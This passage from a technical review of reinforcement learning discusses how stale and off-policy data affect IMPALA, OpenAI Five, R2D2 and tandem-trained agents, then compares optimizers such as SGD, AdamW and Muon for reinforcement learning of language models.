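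*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) revised the case for V-trace on this point. It proves that even with the correct optimal values, V-trace's policy update does not lead to a locally optimal policy for every possible actor policy. The update gives too little weight to actions that the learner takes much more often than the actor did. Mixing in fresh data reduces the bias. In the two-action example, if half the samples come from the learner's own policy and so have a weight of 1, the learned value is

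$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that some fresh data is necessary to keep the variance of V-trace's estimates bounded. The V-trace correction alone is therefore not enough for agents that rely heavily on replay.

### How much the correction helped IMPALA

Espeholt and colleagues compared four versions of IMPALA, each handling delay differently, on five DeepMind Lab tasks. The first had no correction. The second added a tiny constant during the gradient calculation to avoid numerical problems when taking the logarithm of a very small probability. The third, called "1-step", used importance weights in the policy update but not in the value target. The fourth used full V-trace.

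They ran each version without replay and then with a replay memory of 10,000 trajectories that supplied half of every batch. Each version got the same 24 combinations of settings, including the learning rate and RMSProp's small constant. The table gives the average final return over the best three combinations, without replay first and with replay second:

| Task | No correction | Tiny constant | 1-step | V-trace |
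|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 / 35.0 | 44.2 / 30.4 | 51.8 / 54.7 | 46.8 / 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 / 21.1 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 32.9 / 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 31.3 / 34.5 |
| Finding goals | 94.9 / 85.0 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 229.2 / 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 / 11.2 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 43.7 / 41.6 | 43.8 / 46.9 |

Espeholt and colleagues called the delay negligible when they didn't use replay, but the laser tag agent still scored 84% lower without a correction for it than with V-trace. The harm was smaller in the water maze, where the uncorrected agent scored 14% lower.

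Most of the benefit came from weighting the policy update, since without replay the 1-step version did about as well as V-trace and beat it on two tasks. Adding the tiny constant closed most of the gap in fruit collecting but none of it in laser tag. Numerical problems therefore seem to explain much of the loss in fruit collecting, while wrongly weighting old actions probably caused the loss in laser tag.

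Replay made the data older, and V-trace's advantage over the 1-step version grew on four of the five tasks. Only V-trace scored higher with replay on all five, by up to 10%, while the uncorrected agent scored lower on all five. The table gives no spread between runs, so small gaps such as 43.7 against 43.8 are not meaningful, but the gaps in laser tag and goal finding are too large to dismiss. In a separate test that controlled the delay, V-trace again lost less performance than the uncorrected version as the delay increased.

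With the correction, delay did not clearly hurt the final score. IMPALA beat synchronous A2C, which has no delay, on two of the five tasks, and it collected data faster. Espeholt and colleagues suggest that asynchronous actors may also make batches more varied, which would offset some of the harm from delay.

### Stale and reused data in Dota 2

OpenAI Five was an agent for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained it with PPO and Adam from June 2018 to April 2019, mostly by playing against itself, and it beat the world champions that April. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how much trouble old data caused during training.

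A training game could last two hours. At first, actors sent each game to the learner only after finishing it, and by then the learner had made thousands of updates. The resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final system, actors sent data every 256 time steps, about 34 seconds of play, and then continued the same game with newer weights.

The learner published a new version of the weights after every 32 gradient steps. Berner and colleagues measured staleness in these versions, so one unit equals 32 gradient steps. They aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 in the final system.

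#### The effect of a longer delay

To study delay, they put a queue between the actors and the learner, so that every sample arrived later by a controlled amount. These runs used batches one-eighth the size of those in OpenAI's later full-scale run and covered about a week of early training. The team rated agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where random play is 0, a simple scripted player is about 105, and the version that beat the champions is 254. A gap of 8.3 points means that the better agent wins about 80% of games. They compared learning speed at a rating $T$ using

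$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to reach } T}{\text{versions the altered run needs to reach } T}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the altered run needed twice as many updates.

Berner and colleagues found that adding a delay of about 8 versions, or 256 updates, between actors and learner slowed learning significantly. They had expected little harm because their learning rate was small and the delay was a few minutes in a project of many months.

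Very short delays seem harmless compared with longer ones. In another OpenAI Five experiment, one agent trained synchronously, with no stale or reused data, and another trained with the usual asynchronous system. The two improved about equally per update, but the asynchronous agent reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in real time. The limit on how much delay the OpenAI Five learner could tolerate was thus somewhere between one version and eight.

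#### The effect of reusing data

The learner drew its minibatches at random from a buffer of recent samples. Berner and colleagues defined sample reuse as the rate at which the learner consumed samples divided by the rate at which new ones arrived. They raised it by cutting the actors to a half, a quarter and an eighth of the usual number. Using each sample 2 to 3 times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the actors, the agent appeared to get stuck below a rating of 75, which is worse than the scripted player.

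More surprisingly, the best run used each sample only 0.57 times on average. Random drawing explains why. Even when the average is exactly one use, the learner draws some samples several times and others never. If all samples spend about the same time in the buffer, the share of repeats in the training data can be estimated from the average. So can the time that samples spend there, since each processor's buffer held 4,096 samples and each gradient step used 120 of them:

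| Average uses per sample | Repeats in the training data | Time in the buffer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 24% | 0.6 versions | Slightly better than 1 later in the run |
| 1 | 37% | 1.1 versions | Baseline |
| 2 | 57% | 2.1 versions | About half the speed at 2 to 3 uses |
| 6.3 | 84% | 6.7 versions | Stuck below 75 |

The experiment changed more than sample reuse, as the third column shows. With fewer actors, new samples replace old ones in the buffer more slowly, so the data are older as well as more repetitive. At 6.3 uses per sample, the oldest samples are nearly as stale as those that slowed learning in the queue experiment. Berner and colleagues point out that fewer actors also play fewer games at once, which reduces variety. Reuse may therefore account for only part of the slowdown. Reuse, age and variety were also hard to separate in Ape-X. The queue experiment gives cleaner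 evidence because it delayed the data without changing the number of actors.

#### How far the Dota 2 results reach

The runs provide little evidence about late training, because the highest rating at which the team compared speeds was 175, far below 254. The team ran most settings only once, but four baseline runs differed by only about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects.

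The runs also kept the learning rate fixed. Staleness is measured in updates, but the harm presumably depends on how far the policy moves during those updates. A lower learning rate would shrink that distance, so a delay of 8 versions might do less harm. An optimizer that takes larger steps would have the opposite effect. No run tested this, but a staleness limit found with one optimizer and learning rate may not hold for another.

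Later work confirmed that delay hurts PPO but showed that part of the harm depends on which policy PPO's clip uses as the "old" policy. With delayed data, this could be the actor's policy or the learner's policy just before the current round of updates. Suppose the actor gave a good action a probability of 0.20 and the learner has already raised it to 0.24. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping against the actor's policy removes the incentive to raise the probability further, while clipping against the learner's recent policy keeps that incentive until the probability reaches 0.288.

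*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) uses the actor's policy to compute the importance weights and the learner's recent policy to limit how far the policy moves. In tests with artificial delay on 16 games with randomly generated levels, this version of PPO lost little performance until the data were very old. Clipping relative to the actor's policy instead held back learning unnecessarily when the delay was short, but the extra stability helped when the data were very old. The slowdown in Dota 2 was measured with one form of PPO in one system, so the same delay might have slowed learning less with a different objective.

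Better algorithms have not eliminated the problem. *Align and Filter* (2026) simulated asynchronous training on robot tasks and found that more asynchrony affected every method it compared, including its own, though its own was more robust.

#### Playing style and old opponents

Berner and colleagues informally describe how OpenAI Five's style changed during training. Early on, it sought large group fights and neglected resources, which led to quick wins or long losses. Later, it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. An agent whose learning is slowed by old data might therefore fight more than another agent after the same amount of training, only because it is at an earlier stage. A fair test of whether delay affects behaviour would compare how agents with the same rating play.

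Although old data slowed learning, OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself. Berner and colleagues did this to prevent strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its latest version and forgets how to handle other opponents.

### Memory states from old weights

A recurrent network has a memory state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses in its next decision. This lets it respond to things that are no longer on the screen. OpenAI Five and the IMPALA agents in the tests above used a common type of recurrent network called an LSTM.

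Delay causes a further problem for recurrent agents. Suppose a network represents "has the key" as a high value in one memory unit, and later updates move this information to a different unit. If the learner loads a memory state that the old weights produced, the new weights may treat it as "has no key". Importance weights can't fix this, because they correct for how often the actor took each action and don't change the memory state. They may also be wrong, since the learner computes its action probabilities from the same outdated memory state.

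IMPALA's actors send the learner the memory state from the start of each trajectory along with the data. If the delay is only a few updates, this state should still be close to the one the learner's current network would produce. A state stored in a replay memory can be much older.

Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of this delay in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, R2D2, used many actors and a shared replay memory, as Ape-X did, but added a recurrent network and stored sequences of steps instead of single transitions. They called the shift in what the network's activations mean "representational drift", and the resulting mismatch in the stored recurrent states "recurrent state staleness".

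They compared several ways to set the memory at the start of a replayed sequence. A zero start clears the memory, which avoids old memory states but puts the network in a situation it would normally meet only at the start of a game. A stored state loads the memory the actor had at that moment. Burn-in runs the current network over the first part of the sequence to build up a memory, then trains the network only on the rest. Burn-in can follow either a zero start or a stored state.

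Suppose a sequence has 60 steps with a burn-in of 20. If the agent picked up a key at step 10, burn-in encodes that event in the recurrent state using the new weights. If it picked up the key before the sequence began, burn-in from a zero state can't recover that fact. A stored state may still contain it, but the old weights encoded it, so the network can decode it with the new weights perhaps only approximately.

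To measure the mismatch, Kapturowski and colleagues calculated the current network's action values twice for the same step, once with the memory that the learner had built up during the replayed sequence and once with the state that the actor had stored at that step. They divided the difference by the size of the largest action value so that they could compare games with different scores. The stored state also comes from old weights, so close agreement doesn't prove that the learner's memory is right.

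The mismatch was largest when the network started from a zero state, especially at the beginning of a sequence, before it had processed enough input to build up its memory. Burn-in helped mainly at the beginning. Stored states reduced the mismatch more and improved performance more consistently, and combining them with burn-in gave the most robust results.

These choices could also affect how much the trained agent relies on its memory. With a zero start, the network never trains on a step where remembering something from before the sequence would help. Updates therefore don't train it to use such information, and may teach it to do without. Kapturowski and colleagues raise this as a possible drawback of zero starts. The better scores with stored states are consistent with this effect, but they could also come from more accurate action values.

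A more direct test is to clear trained agents' memory at regular intervals while they play. If agents trained with stored states lose more of their score than agents trained with zero starts, they rely more on memory. The test should compare agents with similar scores, because a higher-scoring agent has more points to lose, however it uses its memory.

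## Two networks trained on the same data stream

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning from data collection by training two networks on the same stream of data and letting only one choose the actions. The other network usually learned to play much worse. The reasons matter for distributed training because a learner there may also get much of its data from policies other than its own current one.

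### The tandem experiment

The design comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein coupled the movements of two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues used two agents trained with Double DQN, a version of DQN in which the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value. The agents' networks had the same architecture and learning rule but different random initial weights. The active agent played the game and stored its experience in a replay memory. Both networks trained on the same minibatches from this memory, in the same order. The passive agent played only test games, which its network never trained on.

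Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one, which the team calls the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of the states sampled from the replay memory. Two policies that picked actions at random would disagree in 67% of states in a game with three actions and 94% in a game with 18.

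Much of this disagreement may be harmless, because in many states it makes no difference which button the agent presses. The disagreement is also not evidence of different goals. Whether agents that differ only in their random seed learn different goals is a separate question. But the disagreement may indicate how much separate training runs differ. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that disagreement between two value networks trained on shared data correlates with disagreement between independent runs.

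The active and passive networks tended to give similar values to the action the active agent preferred, but their values for the other actions differed more. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some action values, and the error grew as training went on.

### What causes the gap

Bootstrapping amplifies the passive network's errors but is not the main cause of the gap between the two networks' performance. A Q-learning network trains towards targets that include its own estimates, so one overestimate can lead to others. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by computing the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates, so both trained towards the same targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

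Extra updates made the passive agent worse, so too little training isn't the cause either. Both agents scored higher with Adam than with RMSProp, but the relative gap between them hardly changed. Each pair used the same optimizer for both networks, so this experiment doesn't show how two optimizers would differ on one data stream.

The data are a better explanation. After an initial period, a Double DQN agent acts randomly 1% of the time. In a game with four actions and a fixed policy, it would choose an action other than its preferred one 0.75% of the time, or in about one transition in every four minibatches of 32.

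Suppose going left is worth 5 in some state and going right is worth 3, but a network wrongly estimates "right" at 6. If this is the active network, the agent goes right and gets less than predicted, and the next updates lower the estimate. If it is the passive network, the active agent keeps going left, so the data rarely include what happens after going right. The passive agent makes the mistake only in test games, so its network never learns from the mistake.

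Several experiments fit this account. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's score when the active agent took more random actions. When the game itself randomly repeated the previous action, the gap didn't change substantially, presumably because this didn't add new actions to the data. Giving the passive agent a larger replay memory mostly delayed its shortfall. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared.

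#### Splitting one agent in two

In the basic experiment, the two networks start with different weights, so small initial differences could grow. The forked tandem rules this out by training one agent normally for part of the run and then splitting it into two identical copies. The active copy stops learning but supplies the data, while the passive copy continues to train. The passive copy's performance collapsed even though it started with a good policy and, in the simplest version, its new data came from that same policy.

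| Passive training after the split | Result |
|---|---|
| Q-learning on new data from the frozen policy | Rapid collapse in all but the easiest games |
| Q-learning on the data already in the replay memory | Slower collapse |
| Q-learning on data from an active copy that trains for a million steps, returns to its weights at the split and starts again | Better than with a frozen policy, with no clear difference from a frozen memory |
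| Learning the value of the frozen policy, without trying to improve on it | Collapse |
| Predicting the returns that the frozen policy actually earned | Collapse, despite accurate predictions on the training data |
| Training only the output layer | Much weaker collapse |

Predicting actual returns is ordinary supervised learning, without bootstrapping or a maximum over estimated values. The network predicted the outcomes of common actions well, but its errors on rare actions were large enough to ruin the policy that relied on its predictions. This is strong evidence that the collapse does not require Q-learning's own sources of overestimation.

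The last row suggests that the deeper layers are part of the problem. Because a deep network uses the same weights for many states and actions, training it on a common action can also change its estimates for rare ones. In the basic tandem, too, the passive agent did better the more layers it took from the active network, and matched the active agent when it trained only its own output layer.

The explanation consistent with all these tests is that the data cover some actions poorly and the network generalises wrongly to them. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action, not only the one in the data, the gap shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games. But Ostrovski and colleagues did not measure the faulty generalisation directly, and they contradict themselves on network size. In the main text,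 they report that the gap was smaller in wider networks and larger in deeper ones, but in the appendix they describe the opposite pattern.

#### A test with a learned model

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the tandem effect was also common across 31 tasks with DreamerV3, even though one might expect an agent that learns a model of its environment to depend less on who collected the data. DreamerV3 trains its policy on experience generated by its model. In a simple maze, the active agent's final route led through places it had visited a median of 650 times during training. The median was 37 for the tandem agent's route, so its model had much less training data from the places its own policy led to.

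Chen and colleagues also trained agents on the active agent's complete data from the start. Adding about 10% self-generated data generally restored their performance. An average of only 5.67% was enough if the agents collected it when the model made unusually large errors on their own play. These small shares are similar to the Atari results, even though the learning algorithm is very different.

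### How much one update changes the policy

Ordinary training updates also change a network's preferred actions in states outside the minibatch. Schaul and colleagues call the rapid change in preferred actions policy churn. To measure it, they compared the current network with the target network at moments when the target network was exactly one update behind. They counted how often the two networks' preferred actions differed across a batch of states from the replay memory.

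Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for a version of R2D2. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. At 10% per update, the preferred action in an average state would change a million times over a typical run of ten million updates.

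Many of these changes must be reversals or repeated switches in the same states. If each R2D2 update changed the policy in a random 6% of states, the policy would change at least once in 99.8% of states within 100 updates. Yet policies 100 updates apart generally differed in only 20% to 60% of states, not much more than policies 20 updates apart.

#### Optimizers and learning rates

Schaul and colleagues compared SGD, RMSProp and Adam in Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. Using a neural network instead of a table of values was by far the factor most closely associated with churn. They tuned the settings for fast learning, with a learning rate of 0.01 for SGD and 0.001 for the other two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of step size.

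Reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 in Catch lowered churn after the agent had mastered the game. In a preliminary experiment with IMPALA, churn fell to zero as the learning rate did.

Churn stayed high in a forked tandem with fixed data, and also with actual returns in place of bootstrapped targets, so neither changing data nor changing targets is its main cause. Training only the output layer reduced churn sharply, and the same change weakened the collapse in the earlier study. Churn may therefore help explain the tandem effect, because one minibatch can change decisions in many other states, and an agent that never acts on those changes gets little data on which of them were bad.

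#### Why the score can stay the same

In Pong, an update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the score had levelled off. An agent can change its policy this much without losing points if several actions lead to the same result. In Catch, for example, if the ball is five rows above the paddle and two columns to the left, the paddle can make its two moves to the left at any point in the next five steps. If the ball is only two rows up, the paddle has to move left now.

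After the agents had learned Catch, churn became concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference, while changes in critical states became less and less frequent. Schaul and colleagues use the term "null space" for a set of policies that have equal value in every state. They think much of the churn on Atari also stays within or near such a set, but the evidence for Catch is more direct because they could calculate the true value of every action.

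Churn can even help, because an agent whose preferred actions keep changing tries different ones. Double DQN did well in many Atari games when it took no deliberately random actions after the start of training. Its performance often collapsed when it also chose its actions with the target network, which stayed fixed for 7,500 updates at a time.

Removing random actions hurt R2D2 more than Double DQN and seemed to reduce R2D2's exploration in half the games. It went through about ten thousand different networks during training, compared with ten million for Double DQN, because it used larger batches, more parallel actors and less replay. Schaul and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons for the difference, along with Double DQN's random start. If so, a distributed setup can reduce exploration by making fewer updates for the same amount of experience.

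### How value churn and policy churn can reinforce each other

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, distinguish policy churn from value churn, which is a change in the estimated value of states and actions outside the minibatch. Let $x$ be a state and action in the minibatch, $\bar{x}$ another state and action, and $\delta$ the prediction error on $x$. After one small SGD step on $x$, the estimate for $\bar{x}$ changes by about

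$$\eta\; \nabla_\theta Q(\bar{x})^\top \nabla_\theta Q(x)\; \delta$$

The product of the two gradients is large when the same weights strongly affect both estimates. If it is half as large as the product of $\nabla_\theta Q(x)$ with itself, an update that raises the estimate for $x$ by 0.1 raises the estimate for $\bar{x}$ by about 0.05. That could make the action in $\bar{x}$ the preferred one if its estimate was less than 0.05 below the highest in that state.

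The optimizer can affect this spread. RMSProp divides each weight's step by its own $\sqrt{v}$, which divides that weight's contribution to the product by the same number. Two optimizers could therefore make the same correction to $x$ but change other states differently. This follows from the update rules, but the Catch comparison is too coarse to show how large the effect is.

Value churn and policy churn can form a loop in an agent with separate policy and value networks:

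1. An update to the value network also changes its estimates outside the minibatch.
2. The policy network trains on these estimates, so it shifts towards different actions, including in states outside its own minibatch.
3. The new policy picks different next actions for the value network's targets, which changes the next value update.

Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. PPO has a related problem. Its clip applies only to the samples in the current minibatch, so an update on one minibatch can push the policy past the limit in states from another.

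The proposed remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of data at each update and penalises changes in the network's outputs on that batch. It consistently improved Double DQN on a set of simplified Atari games. It also helped larger PPO networks. On the Ant robot task, with layers four times the usual width, it raised the average return over six seeds from 3,014 to 4,917.

CHAIN also raised most scores in offline learning, where the data are fixed, so better exploration can't explain the gains. Breaking the loop may not explain them either. The loop can't occur in IQL, one of the offline algorithms, because IQL trains its value networks without using the policy network, but CHAIN still improved most of IQL's results. Reducing churn may help for simpler reasons, such as keeping each update from undoing earlier ones.

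These gains are compatible with churn helping exploration. In the Atari experiments by Schaul and colleagues, agents kept most of the exploration benefit even when the network that chose the actions changed only about once every 1,000 updates, so agents seem to have far more churn than they need.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that churn got worse as networks lost plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. The paper attributes this to a fall in the rank of the matrix of gradient products (described above) for all pairs of inputs. An adapted version of CHAIN helped prevent this fall and improved learning on four groups of benchmarks.

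*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) traces a failure of PPO to the same kind of faulty generalisation. In a maze with four rooms, PPO's value network overestimated part of the maze, and its policy was still weak in one room when training ended. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it overestimated less and found the optimal route.

### What this implies for distributed training

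A learner that gets most of its data from other policies may lose the chance to correct its own errors. This is an inference from the tandem results. The risk is smaller in IMPALA and Ape-X, where the actors run recent copies of the learner's policy. If the learner overestimates an action, the actors will start choosing it once they fetch the new weights, and the resulting data can correct the estimate. The delay before they fetch the weights postpones this correction but doesn't prevent it. The risk is greater when several different agents share their data, or when a learner relies on a large store of experience from other agents.

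Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. They trained groups of agents that shared their experience and found that individual members could do significantly worse than agents trained alone. They attribute this to the small share of data each member generated itself and to the difficulty of learning from the rest. In a group of ten equal contributors, each member generates 10% of the data. In the Atari tandem, that share reduced the gap but did not close it. A larger replay memory did not reliably solve the problem for the groups either.

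Ostrovski and colleagues also found the tandem effect in the distributed R2D2 agent, using about 500 actor threads on three Atari games. Using hundreds of actors therefore doesn't remove the effect when all of them follow the active network's policy. The result doesn't mean that R2D2 usually has this problem, because its actors normally follow copies of the learner's own policy.

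## Optimizer choice in reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a language model that can already write, reason and solve some of the training problems, so the optimizer changes an existing policy instead of building one from random weights. Researchers have compared optimizers in this setting mostly by accuracy, and in a few cases by what the model forgets.

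In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a pretrained model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code. A correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A policy-gradient step then makes the better answers more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), needs no value network because it compares answers to the same problem with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

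$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An answer may contain thousands of tokens (word fragments) but gets only one score, so this training signal is much sparser than in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers token by token.

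### Removing parts of Adam

Projects that use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically carry over AdamW from supervised fine-tuning, as *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR needs AdamW. Removing AdamW's momentum average $m$ essentially leaves RMSProp, removing its squared-gradient average $v$ leaves SGD with momentum, and removing both leaves plain SGD.

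Two measurements at step 50 of training led the team to doubt that these averages help. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across weights was 22 times as high in supervised fine-tuning as in RLVR, and the cosine between the old momentum and the new gradient was 0.997 in fine-tuning but −0.007 in RLVR. Neither measurement is conclusive. The standard deviation falls when all gradients are small, even if their relative differences are large, and AdamW's effective learning rates in RLVR still ranged from about 0.1 to 100. A cosine near zero is consistent with the team's view that the learning problem changes along with the policy, but very noisy gradients would produce the same result even if the policy stayed fixed.

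The training runs are better evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose names give their sizes in billions of weights, with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems for about 270 steps. They then measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests and one set of science questions, with two limits on the length of an answer:

| Model and limit in tokens | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
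|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD stayed within 3 points of AdamW throughout, which is surprising because it usually trains large language models poorly. The smaller differences mean little because the table gives no spread between runs, and two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so a single problem on either one moves the six-test average by more than half a point. The low score of 47.1 for SGD with momentum comes almost entirely from those two tests. The paper's conclusion that momentum is often harmful is therefore weakly supported.

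With Qwen3-1.7B, SGD's accuracy was 2.6 points higher than AdamW's at the 3,000-token limit and 1.4 points lower at the longer one. The SGD-trained model may have finished its answers within 3,000 tokens more often. That would be a difference in behaviour, but the study did not compare answer lengths.

The optimizers may also differ on code. With one attempt per problem, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 50.5% after training with SGD and 41.8% with AdamW. With ten attempts, it averaged 61.2% with SGD and 59.6% with AdamW. The two trained models could thus solve nearly the same number of problems, but the SGD-trained one solved them more reliably. With a higher learning rate or longer training, AdamW might have matched SGD.

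The team tried five learning rates for SGD, from 0.001 to 10, and used 0.1 in most experiments. For AdamW, they always used 0.000001 and report no search over other values. AdamW may therefore have been able to do better with tuning, whereas in the older robot experiments by Henderson and colleagues, the grid of learning rates put SGD at a disadvantage. The study still shows that SGD can match a standard AdamW setup, which is useful because SGD saved 15.7 GB of memory on the 1.7-billion-weight model.

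When training with PPO, SGD also did about as well as AdamW. In a 500-step run on tasks that become harder as the model improves, SGD scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than AdamW.

### Why SGD changes so few weights

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed if it ended more than 0.00001 away from its starting value. By this measure, the two optimizers differed enormously:

| GRPO training | Changed by AdamW | Changed by SGD |
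|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 500 steps of increasingly hard tasks | 13.3% | 0.16% |

AdamW changed about 80 to 900 times as many weights as SGD, depending on the model and task, though the paper's summary gives a factor of more than 1,000. SGD's changes were spread over all layers. They also had a simpler structure than AdamW's. Capturing 99% of the squared size of the change to a typical weight matrix took more than three times as many independent directions with AdamW as with SGD.

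Adaptive step sizes and rounding together can explain the difference in the number of changed weights. Take two weights, both starting at 0.02, with steady gradients of 0.00001 and 0.0000001. Over 270 updates at the learning rates above, they move by about these amounts:

| Optimizer | Weight with the larger gradient | Weight with the smaller gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, rate 0.1 | 0.00027 | 0.0000027 |
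| AdamW, rate 0.000001 | 0.00027 | 0.00025 |

SGD moves the second weight a hundredth as far as the first, while AdamW's rescaling moves both almost equally. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding therefore erases SGD's change to the second weight but keeps its change to the first and both of AdamW's changes. Real gradients often change sign. If the sign were random at each update, AdamW would typically move a weight by only about 0.000016 in total, which rounding would also erase. This may be why even AdamW leaves about nine in ten weights unchanged.

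Results from the other two optimizers support this explanation. On Qwen3-8B, RMSProp, which adapts its step sizes, changed 13.5% of the weights, while SGD with momentum, which doesn't, changed about 0.01%.

### Muon in tasks with many steps

Muon makes each matrix update similar in size across directions, which strengthens weak parts of the gradient more than AdamW does. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two optimizers on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. A language model gives text commands for up to 50 steps and is rewarded for completing the task. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights for 200 updates. Besides GRPO, they used GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same situation, and GraphGPO, which gives an action credit for bringing the agent closer to its goal.

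A sweep of AdamW's learning rate with the smallest model showed how little room there was to increase it. The table gives average success over updates 175 to 200:

| AdamW learning rate | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.000003 | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.000005 | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 0% |

The averages hide a wide spread. At 0.000003, GiGPO runs ended anywhere between 2.6% and 62.8%.

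Ruan and colleagues compared AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000001 with Muon at 0.00003, using five seeds for each algorithm. Late in training, success was higher with Muon by 11 points for GRPO, 24 for GiGPO and 11 for GraphGPO. The 95% interval for the GRPO difference included zero, but a sign test across all 15 pairs of runs gave a p-value of 0.001, which corresponds to Muon doing better in 14 of them. Muon's gains were less consistent at a lower learning rate of 0.00001.

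Larger models mostly learned earlier with Muon than with AdamW but did not end up better. The 3-billion-weight model trained with GraphGPO first reached 75% success after 30 updates with Muon and 65 with AdamW at its default learning rate. Raising AdamW's rate to 0.000003 cut the 65 updates to 40. Average success over the whole run was then almost identical, 85.6% with Muon and 85.3% with AdamW, and all versions ended between 93% and 95%. The gap was much larger for the smallest model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it completed 68.9% of tasks with Muon and 0.8% with AdamW. But that comparison used only AdamW's default learning rate, so tuning might have closed much of the gap there too.

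#### Step size and the shape of the update

At these settings, Muon's updates to the hidden-layer matrices were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's, measured by root mean square. To test whether step size explained the gain, Ruan and colleagues rescaled Muon's updates to about 0.8 times the size of AdamW's. Muon's late success with GiGPO fell from 65.6% to 25.5%, below AdamW's 38.4% in the same comparison.

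Muon therefore needed its larger steps, but larger steps alone don't seem to explain its advantage, since tripling AdamW's learning rate made AdamW worse on average. This suggests that Muon stays stable at step sizes that destabilise AdamW. This interpretation is complicated by the rescaling, which also changed how the updates were distributed among layers. The comparison also involved different sets of weights. Muon trained only the hidden matrices, about 72% of the smallest model's weights, while AdamW kept training the rest at a learning rate of 0.000001. In the AdamW sweep, the higher rate presumably applied to the whole network. A better control would raise AdamW's rate only for the hidden matrices.

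The shape of the updates differed even more than their size. For an update matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_q$, the team calculated

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{q\,\sigma_1^2}$$

which is 1 if all $q$ directions are equally strong and $1/q$ if there is only one. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the average was 0.015 for AdamW's updates and about 0.6 for Muon's. In a matrix with 1,000 directions, those values would correspond to 15 and 600 equally strong directions.

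### When Muon fails on mathematics problems

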